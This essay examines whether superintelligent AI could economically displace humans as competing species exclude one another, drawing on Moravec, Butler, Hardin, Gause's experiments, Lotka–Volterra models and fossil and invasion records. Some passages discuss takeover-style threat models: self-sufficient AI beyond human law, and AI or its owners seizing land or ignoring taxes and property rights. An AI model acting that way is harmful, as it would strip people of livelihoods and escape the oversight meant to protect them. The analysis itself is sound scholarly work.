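# Competition, extinction and trade: ecological analogies for the economic position of humans under superintelligence

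## The argument that humans could be outcompeted like a weaker species

Since the nineteenth century, writers have compared the arrival of capable machines to the arrival of a stronger species in a weaker one's territory. In the economic version of this comparison, machines need land, energy and materials, as people do, and use them more productively. Too little is then left for people to live on, even though the machines attack nobody. Proponents take this idea from ecology, the study of how species compete for food and space, and apply it to markets, where people earn, own and trade.

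Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known version of the comparison in his 1998 book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. By his account, sea covered the isthmus of Panama ten million years ago, and South America had its own marsupials (mammals that carry their young in a pouch), including counterparts of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus rose, placental mammals, whose young develop for longer in the womb, came down from the north. They had slightly better metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems, and within a few thousand years they had eliminated almost all the southern marsupials. Palaeontologists dispute parts of this history, but Moravec used it as an analogy. He wrote that superior robots would affect humans in the same way in a "completely free marketplace". Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy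 and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach", and humans who could not afford the necessities of life would disappear.

Moravec qualified his forecast of extinction, though people who repeat the passage often leave the qualification out. The forecast assumes a completely free market, and he thought humans probably have "some breathing room" because real markets are not completely free. Governments collect taxes, and he thought a government that taxed robot industries sensibly could keep people in great comfort, "perhaps for a long while".

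Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, quoted both halves in his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He called the passage a "textbook dystopia" and took Moravec to believe that humans clearly face extinction. The Futurist's summary of the same book, *Robots* (1999), led instead with a long and idyllic retirement for humanity, starting as early as 2050. Both readings have a basis, because Moravec expected machines to provide for people and eventually to succeed them. The succession did not trouble him because he regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children.

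Moravec's superior robots correspond to what writers now call superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at practically every economically useful task. AI in late 2026 is far along but has not reached that level. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to convert the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on the ordinary work of the research institute Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

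### Where the idea comes from

The comparison is almost as old as Darwin's theory. On 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. He had obtained *On the Origin of Species* soon after he emigrated to New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life. He wrote that the watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks extinct. He argued that human demand shaped machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

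Butler expected man to become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and probably to live better under that arrangement than in his "present wild state". He reasoned that machines would look after people as farmers look after livestock, rather than starve them, because machines need people to feed them fuel, repair them and build new ones. He acknowledged that this would hold only until machines could reproduce without help, which he thought a remote prospect. He ended the letter by demanding the destruction of every machine on earth.

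Ajeya Cotra, who studies the future of AI, has since defined that weak point. In the Asterisk magazine interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she describes "self-sufficient AI" as AI systems connected to mines, factories, chip plants and robots so that they can keep increasing their numbers without human mental or physical labour. Once such a system exists, Butler's reason for expecting kindness no longer applies.

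Moravec made the market argument before he added the comparison with marsupials. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) describes an imagined computer network in which AI programs live beside human minds that have moved into software. Everyone trades work for memory and computing time, and those who earn too little to sustain themselves shrink and vanish, or merge with others. Humans do badly there because they need more computing resources. Moravec estimated that a human brain would take under 10^15 bits of storage, but a human with a simulated body and surroundings would take 10^18. An AI of equal intelligence could do without the simulated body and surroundings. He allowed that a few humans might make a living from art with a human flavour, but he thought more of them would gradually give up their human features to use fewer resources.

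Two recent restatements of the argument return to ecology. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, write that if AI agents had survival as their goal, humans and AI would resemble two species competing for finite resources under "survival of the fittest". The chemist Ugo Bardi goes further in *The Limits to AIs*, a 2026 essay that credits the AI model Claude as a collaborator. He applies competitive exclusion, the principle that two species living in the same way on the same limiting resource cannot coexist indefinitely, directly to humans and AI.

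Bardi also holds that the principle governs markets, citing VHS videocassettes, which drove out Betamax. But calling Betamax "extinct" obscures the fact that only the product disappeared. The company that made it, its engineers and its customers all survived and moved on to something else. For the comparison with marsupials to hold, humans would have to be in the position of the cassette, with nothing else to move on to.

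### The argument in five premises

Without the fossils and the cassettes, the argument comes down to this:

1. Humans and AI need the same limited resources.
2. AI gets more out of each unit of those resources.
3. AI expands until those resources are scarce.
4. Resources go to whoever can pay or take most.
5. Humans will lack the income, property or protection to keep enough.

If all five premises are true, people lose what keeps them alive, but they may still be fine if just one is false. The writers above disagree mostly about which premise is weak.

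Bardi himself doubts premise 1, the claim of shared needs. A species' niche is the set of resources and conditions it lives on and the way it uses them. Two bird species can share a wood and barely compete if one eats seeds and the other insects. Even where needs overlap, the overlap matters only for a limiting resource, the one whose shortage stops a population, or an economy, from growing. Plants on a bright, wet slope with poor soil compete for nitrogen and hardly at all for light. People and AI differ in most of what they consume; data centres don't need food, for example. Bardi thinks both need sunlight, and therefore land. AI would collect sunlight with solar panels, people collect it with crops, and a field can't do both at full capacity. He writes that humans "risk being paneled out". He expects the competition to be temporary, because AI would find better conditions elsewhere, above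 all in space, much as trees give way to grass above a certain altitude.

The claim that AI gets more from each unit of resources (premise 2) depends on both output and subsistence cost, meaning the resources needed to keep one person alive, or one machine running and replaced. A machine that does a person's work on a tenth of the land and energy can pay up to ten times as much for each acre and each kilowatt-hour and still break even. But a very fast machine that uses an enormous amount of power could still lose to a slow person who needs little to live. On Moravec's account, the marsupials lost even though their bodies were only slightly inferior. If he is right, the advantage need not be large, provided it persists.

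Premise 3 needs a separate explanation of why AI would expand. Animals multiply because evolution has favoured ancestors that multiplied, but software has no such inheritance. Moravec relied on rivalry between companies. Joy pointed to self-replication, which lets one robot become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Bardi relies on selection, since developers copy and build on the models that perform well and discard the others. For now, human preferences largely decide which models those are. Yang and Zhai are sceptical. They expect most AI agents to remain proxies for human owners, and they think survival-driven designs are unlikely to predominate because they have little economic use and carry considerable risk.

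That is a reasonable expectation about motives, but it doesn't rule out competition for resources. An obedient AI whose owner wants more output will also bid for land and power, and so will its competitors. Moravec's version of the argument doesn't require machines to want anything for themselves. Premise 3 would be weaker if there were a limit to how much the owners wanted, or if the supply of resources grew as fast as demand.

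The phrase "pay or take" in premise 4 covers two different cases. In a market, whoever wins a contest for land has to pay its owner. If the owner is a person, the same rise in prices that hurts tenants makes the landlord rich. Economists call this income rent, meaning income from owning something scarce rather than from working. Marsupials competing with placental mammals received no such payment. This is the biggest difference between the two halves of Moravec's comparison, and it disappears only if humans own little of what AI wants, or if AI or its owners can take what humans own without paying.

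Moravec placed his own hopes in protection, the subject of premise 5. His earlier essay *The Age of Robots* (1993) explains how the taxes would work. Governments would tax robot companies, pay out the money as pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age towards birth. Robots would have no vote. The vote would be one of the few advantages humans kept, and voters' main job would be to defend their pensions. He also mentioned a proposal by James Albus, an automation specialist in the US government, to give every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industry.

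Moravec also acknowledged the scheme's limits. A community that taxed too heavily would drive its companies away. Companies would also move their research into space, and if a parent company failed, its robots would carry on with nobody in charge. In an interview in Elon University's archive of early predictions, he called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". In a 1995 prediction in the same archive, he described machine intelligence expanding from space towards Earth and said he did not think humanity would last long under those conditions. His scheme therefore protects humans only in the part of the economy that human law can still reach.

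### Low wages, a smaller share and extinction

People who make this argument often treat three conclusions as one: that wages will fall, perhaps below what a person needs to live; that humans will end up with a small share of the world's wealth; and that humans will die out. Each of the first two can happen without the next.

Suppose people have a total income of 100 a year, 60 from work and 40 from property, and that keeping everyone alive costs 20. AI then raises the income of the whole economy to 1,000. Wages drop to 5, because no employer pays a person more than a machine costs for the same work. Income from the land and shares that people own rises to 95. The remaining 900 goes to companies that people own in name only. Human wages have fallen by more than nine tenths, and humans' share of the economy has fallen from the whole to a tenth, but their total income is still 100, five times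 what it costs to keep everyone alive.

Two changes would overturn that result. If the necessities of life became six times as expensive, keeping everyone alive would cost 120, more than an income of 100 can cover. Unequal distribution could leave some people unable to support themselves before prices rose that far. If half the population owns nothing, that half needs 10 even at the old prices and can earn at most 5, so it depends on taxes or charity however rich the other half becomes.

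*The Age of Robots* makes the same distinction between work and ownership. Moravec observed that something more efficient can replace a worker, but under present law owners stay owners until they sell. He compared a fully automated economy to feudal society, with robots in place of serfs and capital in place of land. Commoners in feudal society scraped a living by selling services to the gentry. In this picture, wages are low and inequality is great, but the human population survives.

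Extinction requires far more than a shrinking share of wealth. Income from all sources, including wages, rent and public support, has to fall below the cost of subsistence for everyone, everywhere, and stay there. In the 1998 passage, Moravec went from high prices to the end of biological humans in two sentences, though he acknowledged in his qualification about taxes that this step can fail. A shrinking share is still a reason for concern even if nobody goes hungry. Laws protect property and pensions, and wealth buys influence over laws, so a group with a tenth of the wealth may find its protections harder to defend than a group with all of it.

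### Competition without hostility

The argument differs from the more familiar fear that AI would come to want people harmed or out of its way. The robot industries in Moravec's passage have no plans for humans. They compete with each other and "incidentally" drive up the price of land and energy. Bardi makes the same point about bacteria, which exclude one another without having any purposes. Butler's machines also take over the earth without jealousy or avarice.

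Joy's essay also quotes a third route, from a text by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Here people hand over one decision after another because machines decide better, until society is too complicated for anyone to run without them and switching them off "would amount to suicide". People lose control in this scenario even though nobody seizes power or runs short of land, and they could still be living in plenty.

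Hostility and competition call for different remedies. AI that reliably did what its owners asked would remove the danger of hostility but not that of competition, because many obedient systems working for ambitious owners can still bid up the price of farmland. Taxes, property rights and limits on land use address that problem directly, but they do little against an AI that is able and willing to ignore them. The two dangers can overlap, as the word "take" in premise 4 allows. An AI, or a company using one, might seize land simply because seizure costs less than buying, with no ill will towards the people who live there.

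## What ecology says about competition for the same resource

The rule that Bardi applies to humans and AI comes with conditions that are easy to lose on the way from biology to economics. The biologist Garrett Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, put it in four words, "Complete competitors cannot coexist", and admitted that all four are ambiguous. His longer version has three conditions:

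1. Two populations that do not interbreed occupy exactly the same niche.
2. They live in the same territory.
3. One of them multiplies even slightly faster than the other.

When all three conditions hold, the faster population eventually replaces the slower one completely. Hardin called this the weak form of the principle, because it leaves open whether condition 3 holds. In practice, he wrote, ecologists use a strong form, which assumes that no two processes in the real world are exactly equal, so one population must always be multiplying faster.

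Under the strong form, the size of the advantage affects only how long the replacement takes, so Moravec's placental mammals could win with only slightly better bodies. Condition 1 is much harder to meet, because "exactly the same niche" means far more than needing some of the same things. Premise 1 of the argument about AI, that humans and AI need the same limited resources, is much weaker than this condition.

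### Microbes and beetles

The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause tested the idea on *Paramecium*, a single-celled creature that eats bacteria. In experiments reported in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), he kept two species in small tubes and fed them a fixed daily ration of bacteria. When each species lived alone on the smaller of his two rations, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64.

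When he put them together, both grew for five days, to about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. By then they were using the whole ration. A unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, so its 25 units ate as much as 41 units of *P. aurelia*. Together that made the equivalent of 106 units, almost exactly what *P. aurelia* reached alone. After that, either species could grow only if the other declined, and *P. aurelia* displaced *P. caudatum* entirely.

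The result depended on the conditions in the tube. The bacterium that Gause used as food gave off waste that held *P. caudatum* back. Without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia* but still tolerated waste less well, so either species could win, depending on whether growth rate or waste tolerance mattered more. According to Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook summary of the experiments, *P. caudatum* coexisted with a third species, *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast.

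The American ecologist Thomas Park spent some twenty years studying two species of flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum* and *Tribolium confusum*, which he kept together in containers of flour. In the experiments he published in 1948, 1954 and 1957, one species always died out, as Edmunds, Cushing and colleagues (2003) recount in *Park's Tribolium competition experiments*, but it was not always the same species. Changes in temperature and moisture could change which species survived, according to *Competition and Resource Scarcity* (2008), a University of Michigan lecture. Hardin pointed out that even under some fixed conditions, the winner varied.

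In Park's last experiment, published in 1968, one species died out in 24 of 25 mixed cultures. The exception began with four *T. castaneum* and 32 *T. confusum*, and both species were still alive when the experiment ended after 960 days, more than 30 generations. Edmunds and colleagues think this was real coexistence. The beetles eat each other's eggs and pupae as well as flour, and in their model heavy predation of this kind can produce a repeating cycle in which neither species dies out. The researchers chose biologically plausible parameter values and did not fit the model to Park's counts, so this is only a possible explanation. Evolution may also change the result. *Competitive outcomes changed by evolution* (Rael, Vincent and Cushing, 2011) uses evolution to explain one set of Park's data in which exclusion gave way to coexistence, and another researcher's data in which the winner and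 loser swapped places.

### How much competition a species can survive

Gause took his mathematics from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, whose equations for two competing species are still the standard starting point:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂) / K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁) / K₂)

- N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each species, and dN/dt is how fast a number is changing.
- r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates per head when there is no crowding.
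- K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the numbers each species would reach alone.
- α₁₂ is the effect of one individual of species 2 on species 1, counted in individuals of species 1. α₂₁ is the effect of one individual of species 1 on species 2. If α₂₁ is 0.4, each member of species 1 takes up as much of species 2's room as 0.4 of a member of species 2 would.

To find out who survives, suppose species 1 has filled the habitat, so that N₁ equals K₁, and a handful of species 2 arrive. The bracket in the equation for species 2 is then 1 − α₂₁K₁/K₂. The newcomers multiply if this is positive, which means α₂₁ must be less than K₂/K₁. By the same reasoning, a few members of species 1 can multiply in a habitat full of species 2 if α₁₂ is less than K₁/K₂. For two species that follow these equations, coexistence requires nothing more than that each can recover from being rare, as Armstrong and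 McGehee (1980) note in *Competitive Exclusion*. There are four possible outcomes:

| α₁₂ less than K₁/K₂? | α₂₁ less than K₂/K₁? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both species persist |
| Yes | No | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| No | Yes | Species 2 excludes species 1 |
| No | No | One excludes the other, depending on starting numbers |

The last row is how ecologists have usually read Park's beetles. (The table leaves out exact ties.)

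When both species persist, setting their growth rates to zero gives their final population sizes. The first species settles at N₁ = (K₁ − α₁₂K₂) / (1 − α₁₂α₂₁), and swapping the labels 1 and 2 gives N₂.

Suppose a stronger species has a carrying capacity of 1,000 and a weaker one has 500, and each individual of either species reduces the number of the other that the environment can support by 0.4. The weaker species survives because this effect is below 500/1,000, or 0.5. The stronger species settles at about 952 individuals and the weaker at about 119. Compared with living alone, the weaker species has lost about three quarters of its numbers and the stronger less than a twentieth.

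If the stronger species' effect on the weaker rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and both carrying capacities stay the same, the weaker species dies out, because a full population of the stronger takes up 600 places in a habitat that has room for only 500 of the weaker. The outcome therefore depends on how much the two species overlap in the resources they use, as well as on how strong each one is.

A higher carrying capacity for the stronger species can also eliminate the weaker one. With the effect back at 0.4, the weaker species dies out once the stronger one's carrying capacity reaches 1,250. If that capacity were a million, the weaker species would survive only if each rival displaced less than 0.0005 of an individual. A small overlap therefore gives little protection against a competitor whose numbers keep growing, and only zero overlap protects the weaker species however numerous its competitor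 becomes.

### Living on the least

The growth rates r₁ and r₂ don't appear in those conditions, so in these equations a species can't win just by breeding faster. The ecologist David Tilman's R* rule (pronounced "R star") explains why in terms of the resource. A species' R* is the level of the resource at which its births equal its deaths. When several species compete for one resource, the one with the lowest R* wins, because it keeps consuming the resource until too little is left for the others.

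Suppose growth per head is aR − d, where R is the amount of food available, a is how well the species turns food into offspring, and d is its death rate. R* is then d/a. If species A has a = 0.1 and d = 0.2, and species B has a = 0.2 and d = 0.6, their R* values are 2 and 3. When food is plentiful, say at R = 10, B grows faster, at 1.4 against A's 0.8. But A keeps growing until it has reduced the food to 2, where B shrinks at a rate of 0.2. Hardin's condition 3 is therefore slightly misleading, because the outcome depends on which species multiplies faster once food is scarce.

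Gause's tubes fit this pattern. He removed about a tenth of each culture every day for counting, so each species had to replace that loss. Based on his growth rates, *P. aurelia* (1.12 a day) could do so with about 9 percent of the food supply unused, while *P. caudatum* (0.79 a day) needed about 13 percent.

The closest economic counterpart to R* is subsistence cost, so a power-hungry superintelligence would not automatically have the lower R*.

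In general, n resources can support at most n species at constant numbers. *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (Wang and Liu, 2019) sets out the classical proof. A population stays constant only when its growth equals its deaths. With one resource, each species has a single resource level at which this happens, and two species would have the same level only by coincidence. With two resources, each species has a curve of combinations at which its population stays constant. Two curves can cross at a point, but three will almost never pass through the same point. Two species can share two resources if each runs short of a different one first.

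That limit holds only if numbers stay constant. Armstrong and McGehee simulated two predators that eat the same prey. One can maintain its numbers at a prey density of 100, while the other needs 110. If prey numbers stayed level, the first predator would win. But the first predator and its prey go through booms and busts, and the average prey density over a cycle is above 110. The second predator can grow from small numbers because it makes better use of the booms: its growth keeps rising with the supply of prey, while the first predator's growth levels off. If the second predator became dominant, prey would settle at 110, which is enough for the first to return, so both persist indefinitely on one resource.

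Other mathematicians extended this result to any number of species on a single living resource. Armstrong and McGehee found that any number of species can coexist on four non-living resources. But they proved that on a single non-living resource, one species excludes the rest as long as outside conditions stay constant and the species affect each other only through the resource. They count space as a non-living resource, so cycles of this kind would not keep the weaker party from being excluded in a contest over land alone.

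### How different is different enough?

Peter Chesson's *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000), which shaped most later work on coexistence, distinguishes two kinds of difference between species that older theory conflated. Differences in average fitness, meaning how well each species does overall in a given environment, push towards exclusion. Niche differences can stabilise a community by making each species limit its own growth more than its rivals', so that a species that becomes rare recovers. Chesson called anything that narrows the fitness gap an equalising mechanism. Such mechanisms make coexistence easier, but without stabilisation they only slow the decline of the less fit species.

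For the Lotka–Volterra equations, niche overlap can be written as ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁) and the fitness ratio as (K₁/K₂) × √(α₂₁/α₁₂). Both species persist if the fitness ratio lies between ρ and 1/ρ. In the worked example above, ρ is 0.4 and the fitness ratio is 2, which is below the upper limit of 2.5. Raising the stronger species' effect on the weaker one to 0.6 lowers the limit to about 2.04 and raises the ratio to about 2.45, so the weaker species dies out. If the stronger species had a thousandfold advantage in fitness, the weaker one would persist only if ρ were below 0.001.

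A weaker competitor can survive in places the stronger one can't use. The Michigan lecture describes an experiment on the Scottish coast in which researchers used cages and moved slabs of rock to separate two species of barnacle, *Balanus* and *Chthamalus*. *Chthamalus* could live well on the lower rocks, but only where *Balanus* wasn't there to crush it. It survives higher up, where *Balanus* can't, because it can withstand drying out for longer.

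### Hardin's savings bank

Hardin used a bank with two depositors to show how a tiny advantage lets one competitor displace the other completely. One depositor earns 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each depositor in proportion to what he holds. Eventually the depositor earning 2.01 percent has all the money.

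The faster-growing account takes a long time to crowd out the other. Suppose each depositor starts with $500,000. Because the bank confiscates money in proportion to holdings, it doesn't change the ratio between the two accounts, which grows by a factor of 1.0201/1.02, or about 1.000098, each year. Reaching 1,000 to 1 takes ln(1,000)/ln(1.000098), or about 70,000 years. The accounts double roughly every 35 years, so by then the bank will have confiscated a million dollars about 2,000 times. The slower depositor will have about $1,000 left, and his balance will eventually drop below a penny.

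Without the confiscation, the ratio still reaches 1,000 to 1 in about 70,000 years, but the slower depositor never becomes poorer, because his balance keeps doubling every 35 years. The gap in interest rates shrinks his share of the total towards zero, but he loses money only through the confiscation. Hardin called the story "very strange economics but quite normal biology". The confiscation stands for the limited food and shelter in any natural environment. Its nearest equivalents in an economy are outright seizure and a fixed resource that more and more buyers want.

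The outcome also depends on how the bank confiscates money. If it spared the first $100,000 in each account and took its million from the rest, the smaller account would lose a smaller percentage each time, which makes the exemption a stabilising mechanism in Chesson's terms. The slower depositor would settle at about $493,000 after each confiscation. Even with a wider gap in interest rates, he would never fall below $100,000.

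### The charge of circularity

Critics objected early on that no experiment could refute the principle. If one of two similar species dies out, ecologists take that as confirmation, and if both survive, they conclude that the niches must have differed and look for the difference. Hardin quoted three British ecologists who saw "a danger of a circular process" in this reasoning.

Hardin agreed with the description and defended the practice. Newton's first law describes a body that no force acts on, but no such body exists, because all bodies attract each other. An observer who saw a body move in a straight line would say it confirmed the law, and if the body curved, the observer would attribute the curve to a force. Scientists accept the law anyway because they test it as part of a larger theory that makes predictions. Hardin thought competitive exclusion would be justified in the same way,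 as part of a larger ecological theory that was still incomplete.

This is a fair defence of the principle as a guide to research, but it makes the principle much less useful for forecasting. Hardin accepted that when two species are about to meet, an ecologist can usually say only that A will eliminate B, that B will eliminate A, or that the two are or will become ecologically different. Someone who predicts that AI will displace humans therefore has to show separately how much their niches overlap. Newton's law came with a theory of gravity that gives the size of the forces, but ecologists can seldom measure niches that well.

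In *Moving beyond the "Diversity Paradox"*, Simha, Pardo-De la Hoz and Carley (2022) argue that ecologists wrongly treat exclusion as normal and coexistence as a puzzle, when nature is full of coexisting species. In an extreme case given by Wang and Liu, a single gram of rainforest soil can contain between 2,000 and 18,000 distinct microbial genomes. Yet in the recent studies that Simha and colleagues surveyed, an average of only about 41 percent of the species pairs tested met the criteria for stable coexistence. They suggest that natural communities may rarely be in equilibrium, and that ecologists are better at detecting competition than whatever offsets it. They would start by assuming coexistence and ask what prevents it.

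### From species to merchants

Hardin also applied the competitive exclusion principle to markets. He thought the idea might have begun in economics, though the passage he cited was written well after *On the Origin of Species*. It comes from a dispute between two French mathematicians about two merchants who sell identical goods. By Hardin's account, Antoine Augustin Cournot had supposed that the merchants would cut prices only until neither could gain by going lower. Joseph Bertrand objected in 1883 that there is no such stopping point, because whoever charges less takes all the customers. Hardin agreed with Bertrand and read the passage as an economic version of competitive exclusion.

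Two merchants with the same costs, however, can both stay in business on thin margins, because neither can sell below cost forever. Exclusion happens when one has lower costs and can charge a price that would ruin the other. Even then the loser, like the makers of Betamax, can move into another line of business.

Hardin then explained much of economic life as an attempt to escape exclusion. A competitor who expects to win favours unrestrained competition. One who has doubts forms a cartel or lobbies for laws that limit price cutting. Workers form unions and press for minimum wages for similar reasons. A firm can also make its product slightly different and protect the difference with patents, which Hardin compared to a species moving into a new niche. Society passes antitrust laws to stop competition from ending in monopoly, or lets the monopoly form and then regulates or expropriates it.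 If Hardin was right, people have long known how to stop exclusion before it is complete, mostly by changing the rules.

He also had doubts about free international trade. He thought its supporters assumed either that Cournot was right or that new niches would keep appearing endlessly, and that opinion on tariffs would have to change if those assumptions failed. He did not mention comparative advantage, which can let a less productive country keep trading with a more productive one.

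Simha and colleagues object to how Hardin moved between biology and economics. He supported the biological principle with what "any competitor knows" about markets, then used the biology to make monopoly look like the natural result of competition. They connect this to his politics, which they describe as eugenicist and nativist. Their criticism weakens any market forecast based on Hardin's version of the principle, because part of the apparent biological evidence began as an assumption about economics. It does not affect Gause's cultures or the Lotka–Volterra equations, since neither depends on Hardin's views on business.

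## What the record of extinctions shows

Moravec presented the South American marsupials as an example of a general rule. In the passage Joy quoted, he wrote that "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." Theory alone gives no reason to expect this, since a weaker species can persist if its needs overlap little enough with the stronger one's. The two large bodies of evidence on how often weaker species persist are fossils and records of the species that people have carried around the world.

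### The American interchange

Palaeontologists call Moravec's example the Great American Biotic Interchange, and he was right that it was lopsided. *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry of the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues, 2020) reports that 45 percent of South America's living mammal genera (groups of closely related species) descend from northern immigrants, while only 10 percent of North America's, excluding Central America, descend from southern ones.

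South America's native mammals included many placentals as well as marsupials. The fossil database that Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022) compiled for *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators* contains 264 species of marsupials and their close relatives, 477 of native hoofed mammals, and 397 of sloths, armadillos and their kin. The last two groups are placentals. Rodents had lived there since about 41 million years ago and monkeys since about 29 million, according to *The latitudinal diversity gradient in South American mammals revisited*. Many of the losers were therefore placentals too, so better placental metabolisms can't explain why they lost.

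The exchange also took far longer than "a few thousand years". The isthmus closed about three million years ago, and *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* notes that some animals crossed earlier. Carrillo and colleagues date the whole exchange from about ten million years ago into the Pleistocene, the period of ice ages that began 2.6 million years ago. The claim that almost all the marsupials disappeared is also wrong. *Gastrointestinal helminths of opossums*, a study of parasites in Bolivia, counts more than 125 living species of opossum. Some marsupials moved north, and the Virginia opossum now lives from Canada to Costa Rica, according to *Didelphis spp. opossums and their parasites in the Americas*.

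Carrillo and colleagues used nearly 20,000 fossil finds to work out why northern mammals were more successful. They were no better at spreading. In the Pleistocene, the estimated rate of dispersal was 0.65 per genus per million years southward and 0.60 northward, a difference within the margin of error. Nor did immigrants diversify significantly faster in the south than in the north. But more of the south's native mammals went extinct. From the late Miocene to the Pliocene (5.3 to 2.6 million years ago), the number of native genera fell by 52 percent in South America and by 25 percent in North America. The number of immigrant genera in the south quadrupled only afterwards, in the Pleistocene. If competition had caused the losses, one would expect the immigrant genera to have multiplied first.

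Something else may have killed many of the natives. About 3.3 million years ago, the Argentine Pampas lost 37 percent of its genera and 53 percent of its species, just after a meteorite struck there and as the climate cooled and dried. Carrillo and colleagues can't tie the continent's losses to that event because their time intervals are too long. Their southern fossils also come mostly from temperate regions, and the tropics may have a different history. In Panama, mammals of southern origin made up 5 percent of the fauna in the early Miocene and make up 57 percent today.

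The sparassodonts, meat-eating relatives of marsupials, were the nearest thing to Moravec's pouched tigers. The largest weighed about 200 kilograms, and one of the last, *Thylacosmilus atrox*, was a sabre-tooth of about 120 kilograms. Tarquini and colleagues estimated from 352 fossils of 66 species that extinctions began to outpace new species about 17 million years ago. The northern carnivores that researchers had long suspected of outcompeting the sparassodonts first arrived some ten million years later. Those first arrivals belonged to the raccoon family and had a mixed diet. The last sparassodont died out about three million years ago, before weasels, dogs and cats arrived.

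Tarquini and colleagues found no link between sparassodont extinctions and the number of rival predators of any kind. They did find links with falling numbers of prey species, a cooling climate and the rise of the Andes, but most of these were barely statistically significant. The evidence against competition as the cause is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative.

*No evidence for niche competition in the extinction of the South American saber-tooth species* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) compared the climates in which *Thylacosmilus* and two sabre-toothed cats of northern origin lived. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the climate overlap of *Thylacosmilus* was 0.1 with one cat and 0.34 with the other. No fossils of the second cat are known from Argentina, the only place where *Thylacosmilus* fossils have been found. The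 main comparison uses only 28 fossils, so it adds only a little to the argument from timing.

Predation by the newcomers is another possible cause. Faurby and Svenning (2016) argue in *The asymmetry in the Great American Biotic Interchange in mammals* that southern mammals were more vulnerable to predators because they had not evolved alongside placental carnivores. Deer, llamas and other even-toed hoofed mammals had, and 21 of their genera settled in South America, about ten more than Carrillo and colleagues would expect by chance. But if cats and dogs arrived as late as Tarquini and colleagues say, predation can account only for the later losses. Carrillo told Azar (2020) that the old account, in which southern mammals were less competitive, is oversimplified. In *The puzzling history of South American mammals*, he calls the cause of their disappearance an open question.

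Moravec's example shows that a continent can lose a large part of its fauna and that newcomers can fill the vacant niches, but it gives little support to his claim that this happened because the newcomers had slightly better bodies.

### Introduced species

Modern introductions are easier to study because people saw many of them happen. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (2020) lists introduced species among the causes of 261 of 782 animal extinctions and 39 of 153 plant extinctions. That makes them the most frequent cause, ahead of hunting, harvesting and agriculture. EcoWatch's *Invasive Species Have Led to a Third of Animal Extinctions Since 1500* reports that they were the sole cause in 126 cases.

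Competition seems to account for few of these extinctions. The ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines analysed every documented vertebrate extinction linked to an introduced species. Predators such as foxes, cats and rats were responsible for four fifths of them, Zimmer (2008) reported in the New York Times, which leaves at most a fifth for competition, disease and everything else. People released the Nile perch into Lake Victoria in 1954 as a source of food, and it wiped out native fish by eating them. Sax explained, "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives." A competitor more often leaves the weaker species somewhere to live, as *Balanus* barnacles leave *Chthamalus* the upper rocks.

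Some ecologists doubt that the causes are so clear. Gurevitch and Padilla asked in *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?* (2004) whether introduced species cause widespread extinctions, and called for a more critical look at the data. New predators often arrive along with farms, roads and hunters, which makes their effects hard to separate. Even the famous case of Australia's foxes and cats is disputed. *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions of Australia's endemic mammals* (2025) describes the best evidence for their role as the fact that losses seem to cluster among mammals of the size they hunt. But it criticises an influential comparison of introduced and native predators because the result depended on four poison-baiting studies that had no data on the predators themselves.

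Extinction counts can also understate the harm competition does. Ricciardi (2004) pointed out that a species typically has hundreds of genetically distinct populations and can lose many of them without being counted as extinct. Competition may also take a very long time to drive a species extinct.

*Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* (Catford, Bode and Tilman, 2018) explains how competition could do more damage in future than it has so far. Many species can coexist because strong competitors tend to spread slowly, so weaker ones survive by reaching empty ground first. Modern invaders can escape this trade-off between competing and spreading because people introduce them repeatedly and in large numbers, often without their natural enemies.

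In the standard model of this trade-off, a small change can be enough. The model describes a landscape of equal sites where 1 percent of occupants die each year. The stronger species takes any site it reaches, and the weaker can settle only on empty ones.

- Each site of the stronger species sends out enough offspring to reach 0.02 other sites a year. It settles at 1 − 0.01/0.02, or 50 percent of the landscape.
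- The weaker species survives only if its own rate is above 0.02²/0.01, or 0.04. At a rate of 0.05, it holds 10 percent.
- People then start planting the stronger species, and its rate rises to 0.025. It now settles at 60 percent, and the weaker species would need a rate above 0.0625 to survive.

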